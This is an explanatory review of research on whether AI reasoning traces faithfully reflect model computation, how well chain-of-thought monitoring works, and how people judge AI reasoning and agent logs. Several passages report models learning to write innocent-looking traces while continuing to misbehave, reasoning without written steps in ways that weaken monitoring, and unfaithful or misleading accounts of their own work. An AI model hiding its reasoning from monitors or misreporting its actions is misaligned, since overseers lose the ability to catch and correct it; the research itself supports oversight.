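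A user most needs to know whether the particular trace on the screen is faithful. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts check more than 1,000 individual traces for signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps or reasoning that seemed to work backward from the answer. Of the 389 traces the experts judged unfaithful, 204 (52%) came with a wrong answer, compared with 189 (24%) of the 794 they judged faithful. A reader who notices signs of unfaithfulness therefore has good reason to check the answer, though nearly half of the suspect traces led to correct answers. The experts had only the text to go by, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, so they could have judged a well-argued but unfaithful trace to be faithful.

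### Whether an unfaithful trace is still worth reading

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that people shouldn't treat a trace as an explanation until someone has tested it. They want the answer to depend on every step and the trace to include every important cause of the answer. They also look for sound reasoning, though less strictly, because a trace that faithfully reports bad reasoning will also be unsound.

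The reasoning a model displays can fail to reflect how it reached its answer in several ways. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding the digits and carrying the one. Researchers who examined its internal computation found that it had partly used a kind of lookup for numbers near 36 and near 60. Models also sometimes correct a mistake in their displayed reasoning without comment, for instance by giving the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later using the correct value, 13.

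Barez and colleagues argue that displayed reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer, partly because the model processes many things in parallel while its text has to present one line of argument. The model can reach the same answer by several routes at once, so the text may describe only one of them, or one that made no difference to the answer. For example, one model still answered 12 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" was deleted from a trace about the square root of 144.

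They also looked at 1,000 recent papers that used such traces and estimated that 21.7% relied on the traces being faithful for a method or a safety argument. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did. GPT-4o did most of the sorting from excerpts, so the overall figure is approximate.

One reply is that readers can use a good reason even if the model didn't. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that copies a diagnosis from a similar case but justifies it with textbook medicine, which the doctor can then check. Fok and Weld make the same point with their maze, where a drawn route proves that a solution exists. Textbook reasons for a diagnosis are weaker evidence because they seldom rule out the alternatives. The doctor may also not realize that the model is copying, and so not expect errors when a patient's case only looks similar to an earlier one.

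Another reply is that people who read traces to catch misbehavior need only an occasional revealing line, not a full account of the computation. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) accept that some misbehavior will go unnoticed but still recommend monitoring traces alongside other safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

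Young's data give a rough idea of how much a trace helps such a reader. Written hints changed the answer in about 34% of the runs that contained one. If the trace credits the hint, the reader has nearly all the evidence they need. A trace that doesn't credit the hint is only somewhat reassuring, because the chance that the hint changed the answer is still about 14%, assuming that traces never credit a hint that had no effect.

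The strongest case for reading traces comes from tasks that a model can't do without written steps. Someone multiplying two long numbers on paper needs the intermediate results, so writing them down is part of the calculation. Barez and colleagues grant that traces may work this way on hard problems, and conclude that researchers should assess faithfulness task by task. However, as its title indicates, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) disputes that necessity is enough to make monitoring reliable.

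Models are also getting better at reasoning without writing out the steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, improves unwritten reasoning, and that later training can give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI expects both trends to make more intelligent models harder to monitor through their traces. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind that warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

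凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, says the hardest mathematics problems that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved without written working would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. Few of the choices in an errand like buying aquarium tickets need that much thought, so an agent could increasingly make them without writing anything down. The teacher would then have only the action log to check.

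### Readable traces and honest ones

If a company wants users to be able to follow the trace and so rewards the model during training for traces that readers like, the model may learn to write better explanations or to leave out whatever readers dislike. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) that rewarded models for traces that looked innocent to an automated monitor. The models learned to write harmless-looking traces while continuing to misbehave. User ratings could have a similar effect, because they also reward how the trace looks.

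*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists other ways traces might become less informative without anyone intending it. For instance, a developer might accidentally let the trace influence the grading. Habits the model learns for the graded answer can also carry over to the trace, because the same model writes both.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows how training on preferences can change a model's writing in ways readers can't see. It studies a different kind of faithfulness, whether a summary reports what its source claims, using sources whose claims the model is likely to reject. One method, direct preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of responses to favor the one marked as better. On safety-related topics, a large version of the open model Tulu 3 summarized 90.9% of such sources faithfully before this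 training and 36.3% after it. The share of summaries that reversed the source's claim without saying so rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while the share that hedged it rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. These were summaries, not reasoning traces, so the result only suggests that preference training might also make traces less faithful.

Leaving the trace alone avoids this pressure but gives users a lot to read. In Young's experiment, the typical trace ranged from 827 tokens (word fragments) for one model to 3,818 for another. At three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, that is about 3 to 12 minutes of reading for one multiple-choice question, and an agent's job may involve dozens of steps. Young found no consistent relationship between length and faithfulness, so picking the model with the longest or shortest traces would not guarantee faithful ones.

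Some companies withhold the raw trace and show users a summary instead. This protects the trace only if users' ratings of the summary are never used to train the trace. The summary can also omit the hint, just as the answer could. Keeping the full trace one click away would at least let a suspicious user look for what the summary leaves out.

Training can also target informativeness directly, without relying on people's preferences. Jia and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and alter how the model learns from it. One of their methods blocks direct access to the prompt when the model's answers are updated, so the model must learn to rely on the trace. In their experiments, such changes made shortcuts and cheating more visible in the traces. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, instead reward traces for carrying information about the model's own output. Their method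 uses no monitor that the model could learn to fool, and it helped in all three models they tested, whose traces had become less revealing. These methods are promising for automated monitoring, but a trace can be highly informative to another model and still be too long or cryptic for a user such as the teacher buying tickets.

None of these experiments measured what users do with a trace. The line that mentions the hint may be on the third page, where few people will see it. If one user in ten reads that far, GPT-OSS-120B's 93% acknowledgment rate means that users see the acknowledgment only about 9% of the time. Even users who find the line may not treat it as a warning. A model that writes "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C" has acknowledged the hint, but some readers will take the professor's opinion as another reason to accept the wrong answer.

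## Experiments on reading reasoning beside an AI's answer

Researchers typically show some people an AI's answer alone and others the same answer with reasoning, then compare how often each group accepts it. In the experiments below, the AI only gives advice, and the reader decides. Reasoning helped in some experiments, did harm in others, and sometimes changed only how people felt about the AI. Much of the disagreement between results comes from differences in what readers could check, what they knew that the AI didn't, and how often the AI was wrong.

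### When the reader knows something the AI doesn't

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) ran an experiment in which people had information the AI lacked. They asked 752 online participants to act as hiring managers and screen résumés with an AI's help. A hidden formula determined whether each candidate was a good hire, based on scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, with the most weight on personality. Participants had ten past hiring decisions from which to work out the pattern.

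For the first 20 candidates, participants saw only education and experience, the same information the AI had. For the next 20, they also saw personality fit. The AI still lacked that information, and participants were told this. They decided on each candidate before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then change their minds, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision. Some saw a recommendation with no reasoning, after a spinner labelled "AI is thinking". Others saw either brief reasoning with one line of argument or extensive reasoning with three lines that all led to the same recommendation.

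When people and the AI had the same information, people's final decisions matched the AI's recommendation 88.7% of the time without reasoning, 90.0% with brief reasoning and 90.7% with extensive reasoning. When people also knew the personality score, they rightly agreed with the AI less often, but agreement fell further without reasoning (to 77.3%) than with brief reasoning (81.3%) or extensive reasoning (81.7%). Knowing the score raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning.

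Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that seeing the reasoning makes people use less of what they know. The accuracy figures probably overstate this effect, because they measure improvement over the first 20 candidates, where the reasoning had already made people modestly more accurate. A group that starts higher has less room to improve, so a smaller gain doesn't mean its later decisions were worse by the same amount. The agreement figures, which don't have this problem, show that people who saw the reasoning sided about four points more often with an AI they knew was missing the most important fact.

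Seeing the reasoning moved people toward the AI's answers in both halves of the experiment. This helped at first, because the researchers had designed the task so that the AI would outperform people who had the same information. It hurt when people knew more than the AI.

Research on persuasion suggests that more arguments are more convincing, but adding two more lines of argument made no clear difference to agreement, possibly because few people read the extra ones. The interface displayed the reasoning at 20 words per second, about five times a normal reading speed.

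Unlike the teacher, participants in the hiring task knew exactly which fact the AI lacked and had it as a number out of five, which made their task easier. The teacher didn't know that residency mattered and had no reason to think about what the agent was missing. A display that makes people slightly too willing to agree with the AI in the hiring task could do more harm in a case like the teacher's. The experiment didn't test this, nor did it test experienced recruiters, who might be more confident in their own judgment.

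### Readers who can't work out the answer

People often ask an AI about things they couldn't work out themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) simulated this with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow much of the reasoning but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

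The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The other four each saw the answer with either the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an after-the-fact explanation of why the answer was right, or an explanation of the reasons for and against the answer.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
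| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The paper also gives slightly different figures for the share of right answers accepted, which allow a check on the wrong-answer column. Half of the answers were wrong, so a group's accuracy is A = ½R + ½(1 − W), where R is the share of right answers it accepted and W the share of wrong ones. This rearranges to

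W = 1 + R − 2A.

For the answer-only group, R is 60.9% by this second count, so W = 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538, or about 53%. The same calculation gives 55% for the trace, 52% for the summary, 58% for the one-sided explanation and 47% for reasons for and against. None of these figures differs from the table's by much more than a percentage point.

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about the same share of the wrong ones. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4. Palod and colleagues call traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative" because they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are correct. The results don't fit this description well, since explanations that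 were only persuasive should have raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts.

The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw only the answer, compared with 41.9% with the trace and 40.9% with reasons for and against. The results show that the trace didn't help people catch mistakes, since people who saw it still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

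Even these conclusions are tentative. Each condition produced only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the difference between two conditions has a margin of error of about 14 points. The true margin is probably wider, because judgments by the same person tend to be similar. People accepted wrong answers 7 points less often when they saw reasons for and against than when they saw the answer alone, but this difference could easily be chance. The 15-point rise in acceptance of right answers with the trace only just exceeds its own margin of error. The paper reports no significance tests for its comparisons.

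The for-and-against explanation is still a promising idea, but it isn't clear how it works. In the paper's example, the AI has solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer lists mistakes someone might have made, such as a sign error in a step that was right. A reader who can't do the integral can't tell this objection from a valid one. The explanation may therefore work mainly by reminding readers that the AI can be wrong. Comparing it with a one-line warning would show whether the arguments add anything.

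People were also poor judges of which explanations helped them. They said the one-sided explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the trace, even though R1 had written the trace while solving the problem. People accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they called the trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they didn't, but the paper's figures imply that the answer was right in about 55% of the helpful cases and 44% of the others. People therefore treated an unhelpful trace as a much stronger sign of a wrong answer than it was.

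### Full traces and summaries

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, compared full reasoning traces with the kind of summary several commercial products display. They asked 559 people in the United States to solve ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from an AI chatbot that was right on five of them. People who saw only the chatbot's answers solved 6.18 problems on average, those who also saw a summary of its reasoning solved 6.11, and those who saw the full trace solved 5.46.

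Someone who copied the AI every time would have scored 5. On average, people who saw only the answer scored 1.18 above that, and people who saw the full trace scored only 0.46 above it. The summary made no clear difference to performance, but it raised trust in the AI from 3.61 to 3.83 on a five-point scale. The full trace raised trust to 3.80.

The comparison between the answer and the summary is fair because both came from OpenAI's GPT-5. The full traces came from a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, because OpenAI doesn't show GPT-5's. Fernandes and colleagues chose problems on which the two models scored the same, but the smaller model's writing may still have been harder to follow. People in the full-trace group also had to press a button to see the answer after the trace appeared. The drop in performance could have come from the length of the trace, its quality or this extra step.

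Fernandes and colleagues report that people thought they had solved about eight problems regardless of what they were shown. The full-trace group overestimated its score the most, by 2.44 problems compared with 1.74 for the answer-only group. The two groups' estimates were almost identical (7.91 and 7.92), so the trace increased overestimation by making people do worse without noticing.

People who said they carefully monitored their own thinking when using AI overestimated slightly more than others. This is a problem for any company that plans to rely on users saying they check its AI's work.

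Participants' accounts of how they used the AI suggest why the full trace helped so little. About 35% of those who saw the trace relied on the AI as their main source of answers, compared with 28% of those who saw the summary. Only 21% of the trace group formed their own answer first and then compared it with the AI's reasoning, versus 29% of the summary group. About one in ten complained about the trace or worked around it, and one of them asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

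The full trace didn't make the task feel harder, and workload ratings were between 44 and 46 out of 100 in all three groups. But Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, found large differences in workload between kinds of reasoning text. They had 100 people read five questions about the timing of events, each with an answer and an accompanying text. A quarter read DeepSeek-R1's traces, and the rest read summaries of the traces, after-the-fact explanations, or short derivations that a program built from the relevant facts.

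The full traces scored 4.65 for mental demand, compared with 2.87 for the summaries, 2.92 for the explanations and 2.31 for the program's derivations. For frustration, the traces scored 4.58 and the other three texts scored between 2.04 and 2.42. Bhambri and colleagues tested only the difference between the traces and the derivations for significance, and it was significant. They didn't measure whether any of the texts helped people notice errors.

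The two studies are consistent if long traces mainly tire people who read them. Bhambri's participants had little to do except read and rate the text. Participants in the logic experiment could skim the trace or ask for a shorter version, and they had a hard problem to solve whether or not they read it. A low workload score for a long display may therefore mean that people ignored most of it.

Bhambri and colleagues didn't test whether any of the texts reflected how the model reached its answer, but one rating suggests that readers can't judge this from the text alone. Readers gave the program's derivations 4.86 out of 5 for helping them understand why the model reached its answer, well above the score for the model's own traces. The program used only the facts in the passage, so its derivations couldn't reveal anything about the model's reasoning.

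### Finding the flawed step

A stricter test is to plant an error in the reasoning and ask people to find it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) did this with 50 people recruited in university classes. Each saw six layouts of the reasoning behind an answer to the same problem, some with a planted error. People did best with plain step-by-step reasoning, finding the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reporting an error in a correct version only 7.7% of the time.

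More structured layouts each did worse on at least one measure. When the reasoning set out a plan and then followed it, readers found the faulty step 57.1% of the time and raised false alarms 19.2% of the time. When the reasoning divided the problem into smaller questions, they found the faulty step 90.5% of the time but raised false alarms 20.8% of the time.

Lim and colleagues emphasize that people preferred structured layouts to the plain one that worked best for them. The preference was slim. The plan got the most votes, with 26% against 22% for the plain steps, or 13 people against 11. The false alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% could also be as few as 2 people and 5, because each person saw each layout only once in this part of the study and some of those versions contained errors. The difference in finding errors, 95.5% against 57.1%, is harder to dismiss.

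A larger study had similar results. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, redesigned reasoning so that each step would make sense on its own, with clickable links to the steps it depended on. Eighty online participants used either this design or ordinary reasoning to check four answers to math word problems, two of them wrong. They rated the new design more useful (5.83 against 5.43 out of 7) and easier to use. But they judged 62% of the answers correctly with it and 68% with ordinary reasoning, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The difference between the two designs wasn't statistically significant.

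The new design did even worse at helping people catch mistakes. Of the 37 people who used it, 13 (35%) recognized at least one wrong answer, compared with 24 of the 43 (56%) who saw ordinary reasoning. The difference could still be due to chance. Making every step self-contained roughly tripled the length of the responses, and Schröppel suggests this may have canceled out the design's benefits.

The study also excluded people who repeatedly copied text from the page, to prevent the use of outside tools. This better isolates the effect of the reasoning display, but it removes one way people check answers in practice.

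Some kinds of reasoning error are much harder to spot than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI judgment about whether the behavior in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The accompanying chain of reasoning was either sound or had one of three flaws. When asked whether it contained an error, people said yes for 69.0% of the chains with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound chains, so some of their correct answers about the flawed ones were probably luck.

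The ticket agent's unstated assumption about residency was also an omission. Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common flaw in the reasoning of six AI models, affecting roughly 56% to 68% of the chains they examined. Not all of these matter, because people routinely leave out steps that seem too obvious to mention. But an omission can be harder to spot than a contradiction, because nothing in the text points to the missing premise.

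Having another AI check the reasoning doesn't fully solve this. The six models detected between 30% and 68% of the omissions when asked to look for errors. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90%, but also caused false alarms on half of the sound chains. If an interface showed users all of these warnings, they would probably learn to ignore them.

In Park and colleagues' study, people who missed an error in the reasoning trusted the AI almost as much as people who had seen sound reasoning, with ratings of 3.12 and 3.23 out of 7. Those who spotted the error rated their trust at 1.99. Noticing the error may have lowered their trust, but people who distrusted the AI from the start may also have looked harder for errors. The researchers didn't assign people to notice or miss an error, so they can't separate these explanations.

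### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also varied how confident the reasoning sounded, with words such as "clearly" and "definitely" or "might" and "perhaps". People reported errors in 40.5% of confident chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 50.4% of hedged ones, while their trust in the AI hardly changed. These percentages seem to include the sound chains, because they average about 46%, whereas people reported errors in an average of 58% of the three flawed kinds. Part of the drop with confident wording could therefore be fewer false alarms on sound chains. But they found the largest effect on omissions, which were already the hardest flaws to see.

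Confidence had a more visible effect on trust in *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), where the AI's reasoning stated it outright. In the study, 68 people each saw six factual questions, each with an AI's answer and reasoning. Some of the reasoning ended with a sentence such as "I am confident in my reasoning", some with an admission of doubt, and some with neither. People accepted 96% of the answers with the confident sentence, 91% with neither and 84% with the doubtful one. Trust in the information fell in the same order, from 4.14 to 3.75 out of 5.

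Differences in design may explain why confidence affected trust in Sun's study but not in Park's. Sun's participants saw every version, so they could compare a confident AI with a doubtful one, and the sentence about confidence was hard to miss. Park's participants each saw only one judgment, and its confidence was expressed throughout the wording.

Sun and colleagues also varied whether the reasoning was correct. People accepted 94% of the answers when it was and 86% when it contained an error. The answers themselves appear to have been right throughout, so the difference probably doesn't show that people used the reasoning to catch wrong answers. In the paper's example, the AI correctly answers that Miami isn't on the West Coast, and the flawed reasoning places Miami in California before reaching the same conclusion. Anyone who rejected the answer because of this error made a worse decision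 than someone who ignored it.

The experiment included no wrong answers, which limits what it can show about overreliance. Flawed reasoning made people more suspicious, but the study couldn't test whether that suspicion would help them catch wrong answers. The confident wording did no harm in this study because it encouraged people to accept correct answers. The same wording beside a wrong answer could lower their accuracy.

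Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between showing the reasoning at once (89% acceptance), after a delay (95%) and only when people clicked a button (88%). With about 23 people per group, the study could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points, so timing may still matter.

### Why the results differ

Reasoning is most useful when it gives the reader something to check. The plain steps in Lim's experiment let people find a specific mistake, but most readers of the engineering exam answers couldn't tell a valid step from an invalid one. Sources can help even when readers don't know the subject. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources reduced overreliance on wrong answers and increased appropriate reliance on right ones. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues add that junk sources or broken links presumably wouldn't help.

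According to Palod and colleagues' summary of that study, explanations on their own increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. Kim and colleagues note that inconsistencies arise partly because a language model can give different answers to the same question, and partly because it is not trained to write only logically consistent text. Inconsistencies are a good reason for doubt if they are more common in wrong answers. In Sun's experiment every answer seems to have been right, so the same kind of doubt only misled people.

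The effect of showing reasoning also depends on what readers already know. In the engineering exam study, people who said they knew the solution judged 80.0% of the answers correctly without any reasoning, and none of the explanations improved on that. People who said they couldn't solve the problem judged 46.7% correctly with the answer alone and 58.9% with the trace. These subgroups are small, but the pattern makes sense, since a trace can most help someone who would otherwise be guessing.

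The hiring experiment shows the opposite risk, because its participants knew a fact that the AI could not have worked out by reasoning. Reading an AI's reasoning can teach people something they didn't know while distracting them from information the AI lacks. A display that helps a student with a physics problem may therefore be wrong for a teacher who knows the pupils.

The AI's error rate can change which display looks best. Suppose an AI is right a share Q of the time. A reader's accuracy is then

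Q × R + (1 − Q) × (1 − W),

where R and W are again the shares of right and wrong answers that the reader accepts. In the engineering exam study Q was 50%, and the full trace tied with reasons for and against at about 60%. If Q were 90% and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the trace would give 72%, reasons for and against 66%, and the answer alone 59%. Accepting everything would give 90%.

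For every 100 answers from this more reliable AI, readers who saw reasons for and against would catch about 0.7 more errors than readers of the trace, but they would also reject about 6.6 more right answers. Showing reasons for and against is therefore worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is more than about nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That might be true for a payment that can't be reversed, but for a restaurant recommendation the extra doubt would mostly be a nuisance.

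These figures aren't a forecast, because people who knew the AI was right 90% of the time would probably accept more of its answers. They might also check each answer less closely, since most checks would find no error. None of these experiments tested this by varying the AI's overall accuracy. In the studies by Fernandes, Palod and Schröppel, half of the AI's answers were wrong, which makes errors easy to study but gives readers far more practice at finding them than an accurate AI would.

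## Experiments on checking the work of agents

A person who checks an agent's work has to judge a whole chain of actions, often after doing something else while the agent ran. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, examined this kind of supervision long before language models, in work on drones, military robots and nuclear control rooms. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described as an "irony" of automation that people who only supervise a process lose the practice they need to step in when it fails. Later studies measured operators' "situation awareness", meaning whether they could see what the machine was doing, understand why and predict what would happen next. Jessie Chen and colleagues used this idea to define three levels of transparency, which *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* describes. A display at the first level shows the machine's current state,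 goals, plans and progress. The second level adds its reasoning and limitations, and the third adds predictions, such as the chance of failure. An action log mostly covers the first level, while the ticket agent's assumption about residency belongs to the second.

Nine of the 17 studies reviewed in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* measured situation awareness, and they found that transparency either improved it or had no effect. In the simulated missions described in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, one operator controlled four vehicles and was over the acceptable workload limit most of the time. More autonomous machines made the work less physical but more mental, and operators sometimes neglected their monitoring when other work peaked. The brain-imaging study *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*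 describes an experiment with simulated drone swarms in which trust built on reliability made people rely on the drones more, while trust built on transparency led to more correct rejections.

### Errors in a long log

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin et al.) reports three studies of an agent that browses the web. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent ran in Magentic-UI, an interface that lets users edit the plan before the agent starts, take over the browser and approve important actions. The interface also lists every step with a short explanation, summarizes groups of steps and stores screenshots.

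In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and calculate how much a family visiting the Seattle Aquarium four times would save with annual passes. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the agent got the pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipe list in five of ten, and the aquarium calculation in ten of twelve.

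The errors were small but changed the result. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three added items, but the cart held only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Prices also changed from day to day. Of the three people who noticed this, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price.

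Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state. The interface had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. The agent's assumption seems to have depended on the layout of the website. The aquarium's site has a box for residents to tick, and there the agent consistently treated its user as a non-resident. The Seattle Children's Museum lists all its prices on one page, and there the agent consistently treated its user as a resident. A user who had learned from one site how the agent handles residency would therefore be wrong about the other.

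In some of the ten cases with a wrong result, participants noticed a problem but couldn't get the agent to fix it, and in others they noticed and let it go. One participant saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway.

Letting users edit the plan did little about errors that arose later, when the agent came across a missing price or an unticked box. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) as evidence that involving users in planning doesn't produce appropriate trust. That experiment varied how much users took part in planning and execution.

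### Why a reasonable process reassures people

The second study tested three shorter displays of a finished run. Twelve employees, eight of them from the first study, had to decide whether the agent's answer was right. The first display was a flowchart of the agent's main steps. The second, the citation display, justified the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots. The third listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. The counts in the table were calculated from the percentages in the paper.

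| Display | Wrong results caught | Right results accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 8.7 minutes |

The difference between 39% and 65% is six judgments. Each display also had its own three tasks, and the flowchart's may have been harder. People spent about a third longer on the requirements and assumptions, which could explain some of the extra errors they caught.

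When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." A flowchart can reveal a missing step, and one participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had children. But if the agent opens the right page, the flowchart looks the same whether it copies the right number or the wrong one.

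A process that looks sensible is weak evidence of a correct answer if the agent's process usually looks sensible even when its answer is wrong. Suppose that 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones come with a sensible-looking process. Someone who gives an answer a 50% chance of being right should raise that to only 54% after seeing such a process (0.95 ÷ 1.75). People are probably used to judging colleagues, whose understanding of a method better predicts whether they will carry it out correctly.

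The mere presence of evidence had a similar effect. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed the kind of information they themselves would have relied on. Others looked at only the first of several screenshots.

Of the displays, people on average liked the requirements and assumptions most and the full log least. But when eight of them ranked the displays by how well each would help them check an answer, the full log came first because of its detail. In the first study, people had missed a lot in that log.

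### Faster checks that miss the same errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put the requirements and assumptions beside the full log and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. A green check mark meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant that it was unknown whether it had, and a red cross meant that something contradicted the requirement. Twelve new participants judged four results with this interface and four with the ordinary log. Half of the results were wrong. Participants could search the web and had about five minutes per result.

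The paper reports its findings as Hedges' g, a measure of effect size that compares a difference with the ordinary spread of the results:

g = J × (M₁ − M₀) / s.

Here M₁ is the average with the new interface, M₀ is the average with the old one, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results vary. J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate effects. By the paper's cutoffs, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For example, people correctly identified wrong results 41 seconds faster on average with the new interface. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the raw effect is −0.67 and the corrected effect is −0.65.

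| Measure | Ordinary log | New interface | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Correct judgments overall | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Confidence when they missed an error (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |
| Confidence when they rightly accepted a result (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 |

The slight gain in accuracy came entirely from people rejecting fewer right results. The paper's averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each interface. They rejected two right results with the ordinary log and none with the new interface. In the rule for when checking is worthwhile, the new interface seems to have lowered c, the effort a check takes, without raising d, the chance that a check reveals the error.

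The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary log, people who accepted a result were noticeably more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, but with the new interface they were about equally confident either way. A user who rechecks results only when unsure would therefore have lost a useful signal. The sample is too small to be certain of this. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of 0.85 runs from 0.01 to 1.88, and the interval for the time saving includes zero.

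The green check marks may be partly to blame. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and based them on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete still got a check mark. One participant complained that the display seemed "100% confident". A commercial version would need a model to write the annotations, and that model could add more mistakes.

Participants also tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Many repeated the task themselves in the browser. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces. Several participants said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life.

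### Feeling vigilant and being vigilant

Software is well suited to studying missed errors because researchers can plant a defect and observe what people do about it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect that the automatic tests missed in another two, and failed visibly in the remaining two, where the tests failed and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read, edit and run the code or question the agent, while smart glasses tracked their gaze and software logged their actions.

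People readily identified the faulty code when the failure was visible, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The rate depended heavily on the task, at 75% for a billing function that ignored refunds and 8% for a timetable function that merged back-to-back classes. Beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

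Nearly everyone did some checking beyond the required tests. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did at least one extra check | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all of these stages. The largest drop was between doing an extra check and doing a relevant one. In the billing task, many natural checks would have missed the defect, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to review its code. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of this kind but didn't realize what it meant.

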